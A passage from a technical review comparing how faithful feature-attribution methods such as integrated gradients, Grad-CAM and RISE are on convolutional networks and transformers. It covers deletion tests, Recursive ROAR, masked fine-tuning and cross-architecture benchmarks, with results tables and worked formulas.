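| Gradient times input | 43.4% | 50.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 50.1% | 52.0% |
| Expected gradients | 49.0% | 65.3% |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 56.1% | 68.5% |

Integrated gradients beat random selection by 12 points on ResNet-50 but by less than 7 on Swin. Cai and colleagues describe its Swin results as nearly indistinguishable from random, which is a little too strong for this half of the test. The description fits the other half better, where they removed the pixels with the largest scores of either sign and again fine-tuned only the head. With 50% of pixels removed, integrated gradients lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 20.9%, compared with 38.1% for random removal. On Swin it did worse than random removal, leaving accuracy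 at 48.0% rather than 45.4%. Some of the high scores on Swin fell on plainly uninformative parts of the photographs.

They suggest two explanations. One is saturation. If Swin's output rises early on the path from the baseline to the image and then stays flat, most of the evenly spaced points lie on the flat stretch, where the gradients carry little information. Integrated gradients then behaves much like gradient times input, which uses only the gradient at the image. The two methods did get similar results on Swin. An exact integral would still include the early rise, so this explanation requires that the sum over a limited number of points misses it. This can easily be tested by checking whether the scores fail to add up to the change in output.

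The other explanation is cancellation between features. Their example is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)^2$$

at the input $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. On the straight path the two features are always equal, so both partial derivatives, $2(x_1-x_2)$ and $-2(x_1-x_2)$, are zero at every point. Integrated gradients gives both features a score of zero. Yet setting either one back to zero changes the output from 0 to 1.

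Cai and colleagues propose averaging over several paths, but averaging signed scores can hide an interaction that the individual paths reveal. In their own example, the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and −1 if $x_1$ rises first, and −1 and 1 if $x_2$ does, so the average is again zero for both. They think smoothed integrated gradients does well on Swin because its noise has the same effect as averaging over paths. Adding noise doesn't help in this example either, because the function's derivatives are linear and the noise averages out.

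Expected gradients, which replaces the single baseline with many, gained 13 points on Swin and lost 1 on ResNet-50. A poorly chosen baseline may therefore account for much of the failure, in which case integrated gradients could work on Swin with a better one. The comparison covers only one network of each kind, so it can't show whether attention contributes to the difference.

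## The same methods measured on different architectures

In studies with more tasks and networks than Cai and colleagues' comparison of ResNet-50 and Swin, some methods rank differently on different architectures, but several of these changes in rank come from the test, the software or differences in training.

### Recomputing the scores after each removal

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, compared attribution methods on two kinds of text classifier. They wanted to use ROAR, but redundant features can make a faithful attribution fail that test. Their version, Recursive ROAR, therefore recomputes the scores after every removal:

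1. Train a model and compute an attribution for every text.
2. Replace the highest-scored 10% of the tokens with a mask token.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its accuracy.
4. Compute new scores from the new model, mask another 10%, and continue until every token is masked.

Suppose a classifier recognises a positive film review by the word "great" and ignores the word "liked". Ordinary ROAR masks "great" and then whichever word the original model ranked next, so the retrained model can still use "liked". Recursive ROAR scores the words again using the retrained model, which depends on "liked", so a faithful method gives that word a high score and the next round masks it.

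On hospital records of diabetes patients, which contain a lot of repeated information, the plain gradient looked faithful only under Recursive ROAR. The test still can't detect an attribution that credits the wrong copy, because it eventually removes both copies, whichever comes first. As with ordinary ROAR, the result applies to models of one architecture trained for one task, not to any particular model. That is a drawback for checking a single classifier, but it suits a comparison of architectures.

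Madsen and colleagues summarise each test in one number. Let $r_i$ be the share of tokens masked at step $i$, $p_i$ the model's performance at that step, $b_i$ its performance after masking the same share at random, and $b_I$ its performance with everything masked. The score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{I-1}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\big[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\big]}{\sum_{i=1}^{I-1}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\big[(b_i-b_I)+(b_{i+1}-b_I)\big]}$$

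The numerator is the area between the random curve and the method's curve, and the denominator is the largest that area could be. (Both leave out a factor of one half, which cancels.) Suppose accuracy is 90% with no tokens masked and 50% with all of them masked. Masking a random half gives 70%, and masking the half selected by the method gives 55%. The numerator is $0.5\cdot15+0.5\cdot15=15$ and the denominator is $0.5\cdot60+0.5\cdot20=40$, so the score is 37.5%. A score of zero means the method is no better than random, and a negative score means it is worse.

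One of the two models was a BiLSTM, a small recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and has a single attention layer. The other was RoBERTa-base, a transformer from 2019. Madsen and colleagues trained each model five times on each dataset. SST and IMDB contain film reviews, and Anemia and Diabetes contain hospital records. In SNLI, the model judges how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The bAbI tasks are questions about short artificial stories.

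| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, BiLSTM | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anemia | 1.0% | 18.2% | 4.9% | 12.5% |
| Diabetes | 57.4% | 57.9% | 11.4% | 26.1% |
| IMDB | 3.1% | 25.4% | 32.5% | 35.1% |
| SNLI | 18.7% | 50.7% | −13.9% | 56.7% |
| SST | 7.6% | 26.1% | 37.8% | 32.9% |
| bAbI-1 | 66.1% | 64.2% | 59.1% | 48.2% |
| bAbI-2 | 66.3% | 57.8% | 34.6% | 42.0% |
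| bAbI-3 | 73.0% | 34.0% | 25.9% | −27.9% |

On SNLI, integrated gradients did worse than random on the BiLSTM and better than any other method on RoBERTa. On bAbI-3, its faithfulness score instead fell from 25.9% on the BiLSTM to −27.9% on RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so nobody can recommend one method for text in general and researchers have to measure faithfulness for each combination. They add that Bastings and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at about the same time by planting artificial clues in real texts.

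The same table also contains some evidence that the choice of method transfers between models. On six of the eight datasets, the better of the two methods is the same for both models. The exceptions are Anemia, where the gaps are within the margin of error, and SNLI. A choice between the two methods based on the BiLSTM would therefore usually have held for RoBERTa on the same task. However, the method that was better on film reviews was worse on bAbI for both models.

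The differences between the two columns for a method also can't be attributed to architecture alone. RoBERTa was pretrained on a huge body of text before Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned it, while the BiLSTM had no comparable pretraining. RoBERTa's pretraining consisted of predicting masked words, so it may recover some of what the test removes. RoBERTa was also more accurate on SNLI (91% against 78%) and bAbI-3 (81% against 60%). On the hospital records, the two models received different text, because the records average more than 2,200 tokens and RoBERTa's input is limited to 512.

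The negative score on bAbI-3 may be partly an artefact, because masking the evidence for the right answer can reveal the answer, as it can in ordinary ROAR. RoBERTa's accuracy on bAbI-3 rose slightly when 60% of the tokens were masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

The BiLSTM's attention weights scored highest on five of the eight datasets and reached 77.7% on bAbI-3. Madsen and colleagues left attention out for RoBERTa because it has many attention heads in many layers, and there is no agreed way to combine them.

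### Thirteen methods on eight image backbones

Nishankar and colleagues published an image benchmark in August 2026 that covers many more architectures. They applied 13 attribution methods to eight backbones, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each, and always explained the class that the network predicted. Their main measure was the share of photographs in which the highest-scored pixel fell inside a box around the object. The rankings of the methods on different backbones had an average correlation of 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), where shuffled rankings would give zero. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

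Grad-CAM falls the most, from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2. The boxes are large and mostly central, so a pixel chosen at random would score 0.61, and any compact map centred on the photograph would do well. A high score is therefore weak evidence too. For six of the methods, Nishankar and colleagues added a stricter measure, the share of the total attribution score that falls within the object's exact outline. A random map would get 18% on average, because that is how much of the image the outlines cover.

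| Backbone | Grad-CAM, box | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, box | VarGrad, outline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
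| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Random level | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

On this measure, no method scored above 0.60 on any backbone, and VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel was in the box every time, but about half of the method's total score lay outside the object. The failure on EfficientViT remains, so the use of boxes doesn't explain it.

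The stricter measure also makes transfer look better than the figure of 0.35 suggests. The published scores can be used to calculate the rank correlation between the six methods' order on ResNet-50 and their order on each other backbone. Under this measure, the correlation is between 0.82 and 0.97 for ViT-B/16, Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2, and about −0.1 for both sizes of EfficientViT. With boxes, it is 0.50 to 0.70 for the first five and roughly zero for EfficientViT. These correlations are rough because there are only six methods, four of which are versions of the gradient. But they are better evidence that EfficientViT differs from the other backbones than that convolutional networks and transformers differ in general.

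These results concern which parts of the image the maps highlight, not whether the maps are faithful. Nishankar and colleagues tried to measure faithfulness directly by replacing 224 random pixels at a time and checking whether the output changed more when the replaced pixels had a larger total attribution score. The average correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test found no difference between the methods.

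That result is weak evidence about the methods, because 224 pixels are only 0.4% of the image and replacing them barely affects the output. The researchers also took the absolute value of every score before the test, so evidence against the class counted as evidence for it. A second measure of faithfulness separated the methods slightly better, but Grad-CAM scored 0.23 on ResNet-50 and −0.09 on MaxViT-S. The differences between methods on this measure narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests.

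In the benchmark, Grad-CAM++ was unstable on ViT-B/16 for a fairly clear reason. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each grid position by a ratio of higher derivatives. The formula assumes that the head averages the grid, as it does in ResNet-50. When softmax attention connects all the tokens, the ratio's denominator can approach zero, and tiny changes in the photograph then alter the map drastically. The benchmark's measure of this instability was 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16, though a few extreme images account for most of the second figure. On Swin-B, whose attention stays within small windows, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM.

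The software also affected the results. The instability of plain Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 with a standard library and 0.27 when Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test on 100 images with their own code. They attributed the gap to the library and the choice of layer. This sevenfold difference is larger than many of the differences between architectures in the benchmark.

Nishankar and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so the figures for methods that use random noise could change with another seed. The backbones range from 9 million to 88 million parameters, and Grad-CAM's box score differs by 0.15 even between the two sizes of EfficientViT. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of architecture and size, and they claim only that certain methods fail on certain backbones, not by how much. They also used publicly available trained models instead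 of training all eight the same way, so the scores may also differ because of training.

### Different fillings, different winners

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, from May 2026, measures faithfulness with a deletion test. Its networks sort silicon wafer maps into nine defect patterns. Each map is a small image showing which chips on a wafer are faulty. The test score is the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability as more pixels are deleted. A smaller area means the probability fell faster, which counts in the method's favour.

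The researchers gave each network the method they thought suited it best. ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, got attention rollout, while Swin-Tiny and two convolutional networks got Grad-CAM. Over three training runs, ViT-Tiny had an area of 0.21 and the others had areas from 0.43 to 0.53. The researchers had predicted this because they expected a method to do better when it uses the same quantities the network uses to reach its decision.

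Then they changed what replaced the removed pixels. The main test had set them to zero, which is the background value in a wafer map, and the new one blurred them. The table gives both results for one trained copy of each network, along with a test of RISE, a method that works on any architecture:

| Network and its method | Area, zeros | Area, blur | Area with RISE, zeros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
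| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet-18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

The two transformers rank first when the filling is zeros, but the two convolutional networks overtake them when it is blur. The order within each pair stays the same. The networks and attribution maps are the same in both cases, so the ranking partly reflects how well each map suits the filling. The researchers suggest that rollout marks small spots, and that blurring a small defect leaves enough of it for the network to recognise. They prefer zeros for wafer maps because zeros remove the defect completely, which is reasonable, but photographs have no equivalent of the background value.

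The last column suggests that the original gap came from the methods more than from the networks. RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and scores each pixel by the class's average probability when that pixel is visible. It gives nearly equal and much smaller areas on all four networks. RISE probably has an advantage in this test because both RISE and the test hide pixels by setting them to zero.

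Resolution is another likely reason for rollout's lead. ViT-Tiny cuts the wafer map into 256 patches, and rollout scores each of them. Swin-Tiny's final grid has only four positions for the whole image, so Grad-CAM can't single out a small defect. On ResNet-18, Grad-CAM produced almost the same blob in the same corner for every wafer. Rollout scores 64 times as many positions as Grad-CAM, so comparing the two gives little evidence about attention.

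The researchers repeated the audit on larger photographs of manufactured products, using networks pretrained on ImageNet and one training run each. On the deletion test, ResNet-18 with Grad-CAM came first with an area of 0.41, and ViT-Tiny with rollout came last with 0.77. RISE, which had done well on wafer maps, did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks that used it. The researchers also knew where the defects were in these photographs, and rollout overlapped with them more than any Grad-CAM map did, despite having the worst deletion result. This is a good reason not to treat localisation as a substitute for faithfulness.

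### What carried over

Some findings hold across many networks. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) joined four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for one class fell on that class's photograph. A map that spread its attribution evenly would score 25%. They applied each method to the pixels and to internal features at every depth of the network, treating the earlier layers as fixed preprocessing.

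When applied at the input pixels, integrated gradients and gradient times input placed almost as much of their score outside the right photograph as inside it. Both improved steadily at deeper layers, and at the final layer they did about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did badly except near the final layer. These trends held on all seven networks, including old designs such as VGG11 and much deeper ones such as ResNet-152.

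Much of Grad-CAM's usual lead therefore comes from having an easier task, since it explains only the last few layers while the other methods explain the whole network. Rao and colleagues argue that a comparison is fair only if it applies all methods at the same layer. The choice of layer also affects comparisons between architectures. Nishankar and colleagues used Grad-CAM on the final grid of ResNet-50 but before the last block of ViT-B/16, so the two maps explain different amounts of their networks.

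All seven networks were convolutional, but one result still didn't carry over between them. Blurring the finished map made gradient times input much better on VGG19 but not on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, a layer that centres each internal feature around zero, because it makes the sign of a contribution nearly arbitrary. VGG19 has no such layers, and when they tested a version that did, the benefit of blurring disappeared. Blurring integrated gradients, by contrast, helped on both VGG19 and ResNet-18. Adding one type of layer can therefore determine whether an improvement transfers.

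In *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures*, Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2023) asked whether the parts of a photograph that matter to one network are enough for another. Their main method, soundness saliency, searches for a mask that lets the network keep recognising the class even when everything outside the mask comes from another photograph. They found masks using either a vision transformer or the convolutional network EfficientNet-B7, then showed only the masked photographs to two smaller EfficientNets.

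| Source of the mask | Network tested | Accuracy, full photograph | Accuracy, soundness saliency | Accuracy, Grad-CAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision transformer | Vision transformer | 89.9% | 88.8% | 58.6% |
| Vision transformer | EfficientNet-B6 | 75.9% | 71.9% | 44.2% |
| Vision transformer | EfficientNet-B5 | 77.3% | 73.1% | 43.5% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | EfficientNet-B7 | 78.4% | 74.1% | 58.9% |
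| EfficientNet-B7 | EfficientNet-B6 | 75.9% | 73.6% | 55.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | EfficientNet-B5 | 77.3% | 73.8% | 57.2% |

EfficientNet-B6 lost only four points when it was given only the regions kept by the transformer's mask. Grad-CAM's masks did much worse, but they also did badly on the network that produced them, so most of that loss does not come from moving masks between architectures. The move does seem to add some loss, since EfficientNet-B6 scored 55.7% with Grad-CAM masks from its larger relative and 44.2% with those from the transformer.

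The experiment needs a control with random masks that keep the same amount of each photograph. Without one, the high accuracy could be partly because the masks removed very little. The photographs also came from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet that leaves out most of its harder distinctions. Even a perfect result would show only that the region kept by the mask is enough for both networks, not which parts of it either one relies on.

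### Different maps because of different evidence

When a method produces different maps for two networks given the same photograph, it may have failed on one of them, or the networks may have used different parts of the photograph. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, separated these possibilities with a procedure they call cross-testing. They computed a map from one network, then restored the pixels of a blurred copy of the photograph from the highest score to the lowest, recording a second network's confidence in the right class at each step. If both networks use the same evidence, the second network's confidence should rise quickly too.

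The study applied iGOS++, which searches for a small region that decides the network's output, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Networks of the same kind responded well to each other's maps. Older convolutional networks, newer convolutional networks, transformers and the variants of ConvNeXt (a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers) formed separate groups. In one photograph of a bakery, the regions that mattered to a Swin transformer left ConvNeXt and the ResNets less confident, but left another transformer even more confident than Swin.

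Maps from older convolutional networks such as VGG19 worked well on every kind of network, but maps from ConvNeXt worked much less well on the older ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the older networks rely on fewer features, most of which the newer ones also use. A bad map could also produce a low score, so cross-testing depends on how well iGOS++ works on each network. But ConvNeXt's maps did work on the newer networks, so bad maps probably don't explain the low scores on the older ones.

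This undermines any test that requires the maps of two architectures to agree. A faithful method should produce different maps for a network that relies on a bird's beak and one that relies on its wings. Agreement doesn't prove that a method is faithful either, since a filter that marks the edges in a photograph produces the same map for every network.

Jiang and colleagues also found that networks combine evidence differently, which affects deletion tests. They divided each photograph into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence. Then they deleted patches from those sets and counted the smaller combinations that still kept at least half of the original confidence. ResNet-50 had about 300 such combinations per photograph and Swin-T about 7,300. Swin-T's confidence therefore fell gradually as they deleted patches, whereas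 ResNet-50's tended to collapse.

Two correct attribution maps can get different faithfulness scores because their networks respond differently when patches are removed. Suppose one network outputs 1 only if two patches are both visible, and another adds 0.5 for each visible patch. A correct map gives the two patches equal scores in both networks. Removing the patches one at a time takes the first network's output from 1 to 0 to 0, for an area of 0.25 under the curve, and the second's from 1 to 0.5 to 0, for an area of 0.5. The measure in the wafer study treats a smaller area as more faithful, so it would wrongly favor the first network's map. Comparing each map's area with the area from random removal on the same network avoids this mistake. Because the patches matter equally, the two areas are the same on each network, and both maps get the same score.

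### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The difference that Jiang and colleagues found looks at first like one between convolution and attention, but they traced most of it to something else. ConvNeXt is convolutional and still had about 5,400 of these combinations. The researchers trained new versions of ConvNeXt and Swin that differed in one component at a time:

| Change | ConvNeXt-T, combinations per photograph | Swin-T, combinations per photograph |
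| --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 5,360 | 7,268 |
| Smaller areas for convolution or attention | 3,090 | 4,276 |
| Smaller areas, and batch normalisation in place of layer normalisation | 673 | 943 |

The type of normalisation had a much larger effect than the size of the area each layer covers, and this effect was almost the same in both networks. Training also mattered, since DeiT-S, a vision transformer, had about 2,400 combinations after ordinary training but only 470 when it had learned partly by imitating a convolutional network. A researcher who compared only ResNet-50 and Swin-T could easily have mistaken an effect of normalisation or training for an effect of attention.

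Changing one component and retraining is the most convincing design here, and the test of VGG19 with batch normalisation follows the same idea. To support a claim about architecture, the networks should have the same training data and similar size and accuracy, and either all or none should be pretrained. Each also needs several training runs, because a difference between architectures should be larger than the difference between two runs of the same network. On SNLI, the BiLSTM and RoBERTa easily meet that standard, since their scores are 70 points apart and the margins of error are about five points or less. On bAbI-3, the 95% interval for integrated gradients on RoBERTa runs from −77% to −10%, so the score is fairly clearly negative, but its size is uncertain.

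Researchers should apply the same attribution methods to every network, explain the same kind of output, and fill in removed parts of the input the same way. They should also compare each network's results with random removal on that network. Using at least two kinds of filling is safer, since the choice can change the winner. The attribution maps should have similar resolution. If they don't, researchers should at least check whether coarsening the finer map removes its advantage.

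Some of these conditions conflict. On the wafer maps, ViT-Tiny needed 67 to 97 passes through the training data, while the convolutional networks needed 28 to 36, and ViT-Tiny was still less accurate. Training all the networks for the same number of passes would have handicapped it further. Comparing only images that all the networks classify correctly, an extra check in the wafer study, removes part of the problem but favours easy images. No choice of layer gives Grad-CAM the same role in ViT-B/16 as in ResNet-50.

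A developer who wants to explain one existing model doesn't have to resolve these conflicts, because whether a method fails on that model matters more than why. Testing a few methods on that model and its actual task, with random removal as the baseline, shows this more directly than a benchmark of other networks does. The remaining obstacle is distribution shift.

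## Fine-tuning a model so that features can be removed fairly

A deletion test on a fixed model is hard to interpret because the model's training data rarely included inputs with parts missing. Developers can address this by fine-tuning the model on inputs with random parts removed. A text with five masked words then resembles the training data, so if the model's output falls, it is probably because those words mattered. Occlusion scores also become easier to trust, since occlusion removes features too.

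ROAR also trains models on inputs with features deleted, but the attribution method being tested determines which ones, so each method needs its own models. With random deletion, one model is enough to test all the methods, and the locations of the gaps carry no information about the class during training.

### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, applied this idea to text classifiers built on RoBERTa. RoBERTa learned language by predicting masked words, but such models usually train with only 12 to 15% of the tokens masked. A deletion test masks anything from none of them to all of them, and ordinary fine-tuning can make a model forget how to handle the mask token. The procedure has five steps:

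1. Leave half of the texts in each training batch whole.
2. For each of the other texts, draw a masking rate between 0 and 100%, and mask each token with that probability.
3. Measure performance after each epoch on two copies of the validation texts, one whole and one randomly masked, and keep the best version of the model.
4. Check statistically that texts masked according to an attribution are familiar to the model.
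5. Run the deletion test on this model, without further training.

Drawing the rate at random matters. For a text of $n$ tokens, the probability of masking exactly $k$ of them, averaged over all rates $r$, is

$$\int_0^1\binom{n}{k}r^k(1-r)^{n-k}\,dr=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 20 tokens, every number of masked tokens from 0 to 20 is therefore equally likely. A fixed rate of 50% would nearly always mask between 5 and 15 tokens, so the model would get little training on the lightly and heavily masked inputs at the beginning and end of the deletion test. But there are 184,756 ways to mask ten tokens out of 20, and training covers only a few of them for any text. The model has to generalize to the rest, and an attribution may select patterns very different from those produced by random masking.

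Madsen and colleagues tested statistically whether masked texts were unfamiliar to the model, using MaSF, a method that Matan and colleagues developed for image models. MaSF runs the model on randomly masked validation texts and records the largest value that each internal feature takes in each text. It then does the same for test texts masked according to an attribution, and calculates how extreme their values are compared with the validation values. If only 10 of 1,000 validation texts gave a larger value, the p-value for that internal feature is 1%. Some of the thousands of internal features will look extreme by chance, so MaSF corrects for their number when it combines the p-values. A combined value below 5% counts as a sign of unfamiliar inputs.

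Masked texts passed the MaSF test consistently only after masked fine-tuning. Even then there were a few failures, such as on the bAbI-2 questions with every token masked, probably because very few validation texts were fully masked. The researchers acknowledge that passing doesn't prove the inputs are familiar. MaSF also starts by checking each internal feature separately, so it could miss an unusual combination of ordinary values.

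A simpler check supports the result. When every token is masked, a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. The models with masked fine-tuning met this baseline, while the ordinary ones did worse.

### What happened to accuracy and faithfulness

The 16 datasets cover sentiment, paraphrases, grammar, medical diagnosis, question answering and how two sentences relate. Their training sets range from 200 to about 549,000 texts. Madsen and colleagues found no loss of ordinary performance on any of them, though training took roughly twice as many epochs. Masking every training text instead of half reduced ordinary performance and often made training unstable. Even with half the texts left unmasked, up to three of five RoBERTa-large runs failed to converge on two of the bAbI tasks.

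The deletion test follows Recursive ROAR, which two of the three researchers helped develop. The deletion test recomputes the scores after each removal but keeps the same model throughout. The table compares the two tests on eight datasets with RoBERTa-base, using the same relative area score, where zero means no better than random masking.

| Dataset | Gradient, Recursive ROAR | Gradient, masked fine-tuning | Integrated gradients, Recursive ROAR | Integrated gradients, masked fine-tuning |
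| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | 26.1% | 40.4% | 32.9% | 45.3% |
| IMDB | 25.4% | 47.8% | 35.1% | 35.4% |
| SNLI | 50.7% | 62.2% | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| Anemia | 18.2% | 62.1% | 12.5% | 52.1% |
| Diabetes | 57.9% | 91.8% | 26.1% | 90.5% |
| bAbI-1 | 64.2% | 91.9% | 48.2% | 93.7% |
| bAbI-2 | 57.8% | 96.3% | 42.0% | 98.3% |
| bAbI-3 | 34.0% | 97.3% | −27.9% | 100.9% |

Under Recursive ROAR, integrated gradients did better than random on the BiLSTM and much worse than random on RoBERTa. After masked fine-tuning, it does about as well on RoBERTa as an unsigned attribution can (last row), so the earlier failure doesn't show that the method is unsuited to transformers.

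The table can't show why the scores rose, because both the test and the model changed. Recursive ROAR can leak the answer through the masks, which makes methods look worse. Masked fine-tuning may also make the model's gradients more informative. Madsen and colleagues call the comparison imperfect. They didn't run their deletion test on ordinarily fine-tuned models because they considered it invalid for those models.

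The comparison covered nine importance measures. Two summarise each token's plain gradient in different ways. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and leave-one-out (occlusion of one token at a time) each have a signed version and one that takes absolute values. The ninth, beam search, searches directly for the masking order that harms the model's performance most. The next table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between random masking and masking by each method.

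| Dataset | Gradient | Integrated gradients, absolute | Leave-one-out, absolute | Integrated gradients, signed | Leave-one-out, signed | Beam search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | 12.2 | 13.7 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 51.6 | 56.4 |
| MNLI | 8.8 | 9.1 | 11.8 | 18.5 | 34.7 | 40.5 |
| QNLI | 12.7 | 11.4 | 14.0 | 24.4 | 46.1 | 55.7 |
| bAbI-2 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 41.1 |

Signed scores have an advantage here because masking by them can push the model toward the wrong answer. In "great acting, dull plot", a signed method masks "great" and leaves "dull", so the model predicts a negative review. Accuracy can then fall below its level on fully masked text. Among the unsigned methods, leave-one-out is only a few points ahead of the gradient, and it isn't ahead on bAbI-2. Signed gradient times input did worse than random on several datasets, including SST.

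The occlusion-based methods also remove features in the same way as the test. Masked fine-tuning makes that removal reasonable, but beam search directly optimises the test result, so its high score isn't independent evidence that it is faithful in any wider sense. That score does show how much the other methods could improve.

Occlusion is also slow. On the IMDB reviews with RoBERTa-base, leave-one-out took 25 hours on one GPU, while the gradient took about half an hour. Beam search was too slow for the four datasets with the longest texts.

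### Blacked-out patches and dropped tokens

Images have no natural equivalent of a mask token. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so researchers have to replace the pixels they remove with something else. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) showed that the usual replacements push a network toward wrong classes, an effect the paper calls missingness bias. When half of each ImageNet photograph was blacked out in random patches, ResNet-50 predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton" far too often. It classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. With a quarter of the patches missing, most of the network's new predictions had little to do with the original ones.

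In a plain vision transformer, researchers can instead remove features by dropping some tokens and running the network on the rest, because each token already contains its position. With some tokens dropped, ViT-S, which is about the size of ResNet-50, either kept the label "flatworm" or switched to "sea slug".

Jain and colleagues then tested LIME, which builds its explanation by switching patches on and off. For each network, they removed the top patches according to four explanations: the network's own LIME explanation, one from a second network of the same architecture, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test couldn't be used to distinguish a real explanation from a random one. On ViT-S, the network's own explanation had the largest effect, the one from the second ViT-S had the next largest,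 and the other two had little effect.

Retraining both networks with a random 50% of the patches removed solved the problem for ResNet-50, whose own explanation now ranked first, but barely changed the results for ViT-S. Jain and colleagues conclude that retraining matters for convolutional networks but is unnecessary for vision transformers when researchers drop tokens.

Plain vision transformers are one of the clearer cases where architecture determines whether a test needs retraining. Dropping tokens is much less straightforward in Swin, which arranges them in fixed windows. Dropping a token also has side effects, because softmax attention redistributes its weight among the rest. Dropping an empty patch can therefore raise the output, and occlusion then gives that patch a negative score. The score accurately describes the network's response, but a user could easily mistake the patch for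 evidence against the class.

### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, designed a test that needs much less from the fine-tuning. They divide each image into 16 patches and delete one at a time. Let $d_{nm}$ be the fall in the logit when patch $m$ of image $n$ is missing, and $a_{nm}$ the sum of the attribution scores inside that patch. The in-domain single-deletion score is

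$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\big((a_{n1},\dots,a_{n16}),\,(d_{n1},\dots,d_{n16})\big)$$

where $r$ is the rank correlation and $N$ is the number of images. Suppose an image has only four patches, deleting them lowers the logit by 4, 2, 1 and 0, and their attributions are 10, 3, 5 and 1. The method has swapped the second and third patches, so the correlation is 0.8.

The score depends only on the order of the patches, so a network doesn't score better just because its outputs fall more steeply. This makes the score more suitable for comparing networks than the area under a deletion curve.

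Hesse and colleagues prepared each network by fine-tuning it on ImageNet for 30 epochs, replacing one random patch with zeros in half of the training images. For every 16 whole images, training therefore includes on average one damaged image for each of the 16 patch positions. The test has the same proportions, since it compares the whole image with each of 16 damaged versions. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 took about seven hours.

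| Network | Accuracy on whole images, before | After | Accuracy with the worst patch deleted, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 72.1% | 36.4% | 46.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 76.9% | 41.9% | 54.0% |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | 75.8% | 75.1% | 42.5% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.4% | 82.7% | 57.9% | 64.6% |

Deleting the worst patch, the one whose removal lowers accuracy most, reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by 34 points before fine-tuning and 23 points after it. Distribution shift probably caused part of the difference, but the network may also have learned to use other evidence when a patch is missing. ViT-B/16 improved too, because the deleted patches' pixels were replaced and their tokens were kept.

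Hesse and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning had changed the networks. The probability of the target class differed by 0.049 on average between the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. For the same two pairs, the Grad-CAM maps differed by 0.047 and 0.193. The fine-tuned network is therefore similar to the original but not identical.

Fine-tuning changed which attribution method came first on ResNet-50:

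| Method | Score without fine-tuning | Score with fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated gradients, random-noise baseline | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Gradient, absolute | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Gradient times input | 0.056 | 0.070 |

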